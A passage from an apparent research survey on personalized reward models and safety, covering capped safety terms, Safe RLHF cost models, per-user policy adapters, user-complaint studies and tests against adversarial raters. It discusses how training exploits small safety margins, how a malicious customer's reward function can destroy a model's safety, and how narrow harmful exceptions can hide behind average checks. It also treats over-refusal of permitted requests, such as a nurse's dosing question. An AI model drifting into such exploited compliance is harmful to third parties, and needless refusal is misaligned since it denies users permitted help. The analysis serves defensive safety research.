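The guarantee depends on the safety term's smallest lead. An average lead of 2 doesn't help with a forbidden answer on which the lead is 0.8, and training tends to find such answers because they earn more reward. Cai and colleagues warn that personal rewards may be especially prone to this kind of exploitation because they are based on little feedback. They suggest keeping personal rewards within acceptable boundaries or combining them with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe answers, but they do not test either approach.

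### A separate cost model

In the capped design, the provider has to decide in advance how strong the safety term should be. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced for shared models, adjusts the strength during training. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a second model, the cost model, for harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how the two learn from separate sets of comparisons, one recording which answer people preferred and the other which answer was less safe. Training then looks for the policy with

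the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the amount of harm the developer will tolerate. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, Safe RLHF turns this into a single objective with an adjustable multiplier:

average of [reward − λ × (cost − d)]

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above d and falls when it is below.

In a personal system, the user's ratings would train only the reward, and the provider's own labels would train the cost model. Suppose the ratings make the reward for compliance 5 higher than for refusal, and the cost model gives compliance a cost 1 higher. Refusal then scores higher overall once λ, the weight on cost, exceeds 5. If the ratings widen the reward gap to 50, λ can rise past 50, so the provider doesn't need to cap the personal part of the reward.

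A high λ also increases the penalty on harmless answers that the cost model misjudges, because λ applies to every prompt. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmless answer a cost of 0.1, that answer loses 0.5 points when λ is 5 and 5 points when λ is 50. Someone who pushes hard against refusals could end up with an assistant that is more cautious about harmless subjects.

The limit on average cost is a more serious weakness. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are forbidden requests, complying with one has a cost of 1, and every other answer has a cost of 0. A policy that complies with all of them has an average cost of 0.01, which satisfies a limit of 0.02. Later methods try to do better. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the distribution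 of costs instead of their average.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) raises another problem with learning costs from comparisons, which is that two cost models can rank answers identically but give different average costs. Suppose one model gives three answers costs of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. A policy that produces each answer equally often has an average cost of 1 under the first model and about 3.7 under the second, so it meets a limit of 2 only under the first.

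Safe RLHF also takes a lot of compute because it trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and training a policy for each user would multiply that compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model frozen and trades reward against cost during generation. A personal version could use the same policy and cost model for everybody and change only the reward. A reranking system could be simpler still, discarding every answer above a cost limit and then ranking the rest by the user's reward. That limit would apply to each answer, so harmless conversations couldn't offset a harmful one.

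*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) is the closest successor for people with different rewards. It gives each user a separate reward but assumes that everyone shares one cost function, which it infers from the crowd's preferences. In one version, users also have their own limits on total cost, and the common limit is the most permissive of them. If three people tolerate a cost of 1 and a fourth tolerates 10, the common limit is 10. This version assumes that everyone dislikes whatever exceeds the common limit, which is reasonable for honest users. But one dishonest member of the original crowd might loosen the limit for everyone, and a provider that learned each user's limit from their own ratings would let an adversary control the limit meant to restrain them.

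### Whose rules, and whose mistakes

The user could decide in advance what the fixed part contains. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should develop, determine which policies are allowed. Someone with a gambling problem might rule out encouragement to gamble and want that rule to hold even if they later rate such encouragement highly. This is a good way to set limits that protect the user, but limits that protect other people have to come from the law and the provider, because an adversarial rater would choose to have none.

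The fixed part need not be the same for everybody, as long as ratings don't change it. Tan and colleagues define a set of requests that are legitimate for a particular user. The set can include requests that the general rules forbid and exclude some that they permit. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lets the company deploying a model switch written safety policies on or off for each user. A second network reads the active policies and generates an adapter for the language model. With all the policies on, their 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 97.6% of held-out harmful prompts, up from 80.0% before training. In a comparison that used only the first stage of training, 90.9% of the answers were still safe when the relevant policy was off, partly because the original model already refused some categories. An adversary can't change a switch that the deployer controls,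 but switching a policy off may not give a nurse everything she has permission for.

Errors in the fixed part are harder to deal with because the mechanism that stops an adversary also stops anyone trying to correct them. The table applies the cap of 1.5 to four requests with invented leads.

| Request | Provider's rule | Safety term's lead for refusal | Result after the most extreme ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
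| Instructions for a weapon | Forbidden | 2 | Refusal leads by 0.5 |
| The same instructions inside a story | Forbidden | 0.8 | Compliance leads by 0.7 |
| The nurse's question about a maximum dose | Permitted | 2 | Refusal leads by 0.5 |
| The novelist's scene of cruelty | Permitted | 0.8 | Compliance leads by 0.7 |

The novelist can correct a small error, but the product will refuse the nurse for as long as she uses it. Raising the cap to 2.5 would help her, but it would also let an adversary obtain the instructions for a weapon. No single cap works when the safety term gives a permitted request and a forbidden one the same score, so the provider has to improve that term.

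Existing reward models are a questionable source for a safety term. Zheng and colleagues found that users preferred partial compliance, which offers general information without dangerous details, to every other way of refusing, but the reward models they tested often ranked it last. A safety term copied from such a model would make flat refusals permanent where a more helpful answer was possible.

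### What a provider loses by ignoring ratings

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much users' complaints help a model repair its answers. They had a language model plant an error in good answers, for example by deleting a detail needed for safety. A second model then revised each answer, once with feedback about the error and once without. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 answers from real conversations in which the user had complained.

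| Answers | Revising model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

Automated judges often missed these improvements. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem in a real complaint, a strong language model preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A fixed safety term is also an automated judge, so if nobody listens to users, the provider may not discover that the term is wrong about the nurse's questions.

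The study is less informative about ratings than about complaints, because its users often explained what was wrong, while a thumbs down gives no reason. It also didn't test refusals. Its automated measure of whether a real complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The results for planted errors are more reliable, with a kappa of 0.81.

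Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to sort the real complaints, and it classified 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest included personal wishes, such as a user's request that a pasta recipe be vegan. This division suggests that a provider could limit the loss by applying personal wishes only to the capped part of the reward, where they do no harm, and sending complaints about refusals to a reviewer, who corrects the safety term for everyone if it is wrong. Review is necessary because users also complain about justified refusals, as they did in WildReward's data. It is slower than learning directly from ratings, so the nurse has to wait until somebody reads her complaint.

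### Tests against someone who means to break the limit

None of the work on LoRe, the pull towards the population or separate cost models reports a test in which one person gives adversarial labels to their own personal reward model. The protection that LoRe's weights and the cap provide follows from arithmetic if the basis functions or the safety term rank the answers correctly, but how often they do is an empirical question. CAPTURE's fixed risk limit has been tested against deliberate attacks, but these came from outsiders trying to corrupt an assistant's memory of its user.

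*Bait* (2026) comes closer because its attacker is the customer. It studies services that train an agent, a model that carries out tasks, for a customer who supplies both the tasks and the reward function. A malicious customer can write a function that favours harmful answers, and the paper shows that training on it destroys the model's safety. This customer has more power than a rater, who can influence a reward only through labels.

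The defence tests the reward function rather than judging the customer. The provider uses the function to score prepared bait answers and checks whether they receive a higher average reward. If they do, the provider changes the training loss to penalize learning from that function. A customer whose function passes this test can still train the model for ordinary tasks.

A provider could examine a personal reward model in the same way after every update, and drop the personal part whenever it favoured harmful answers. The nurse would keep her shorter answers unless the prepared set misclassified them. But the average lead can hide a narrow change. Suppose refusal leads by 2 on 95 of 100 prepared pairs, while compliance leads by 10 on the other five, all about one kind of weapon. Refusal still leads by 1.4 on average. A single set of user weights might not be able to produce such a narrow exception,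 but a separate reward model or an adapter could. Checking refusal's lowest lead as well as its average would catch this case, provided the set included that weapon.
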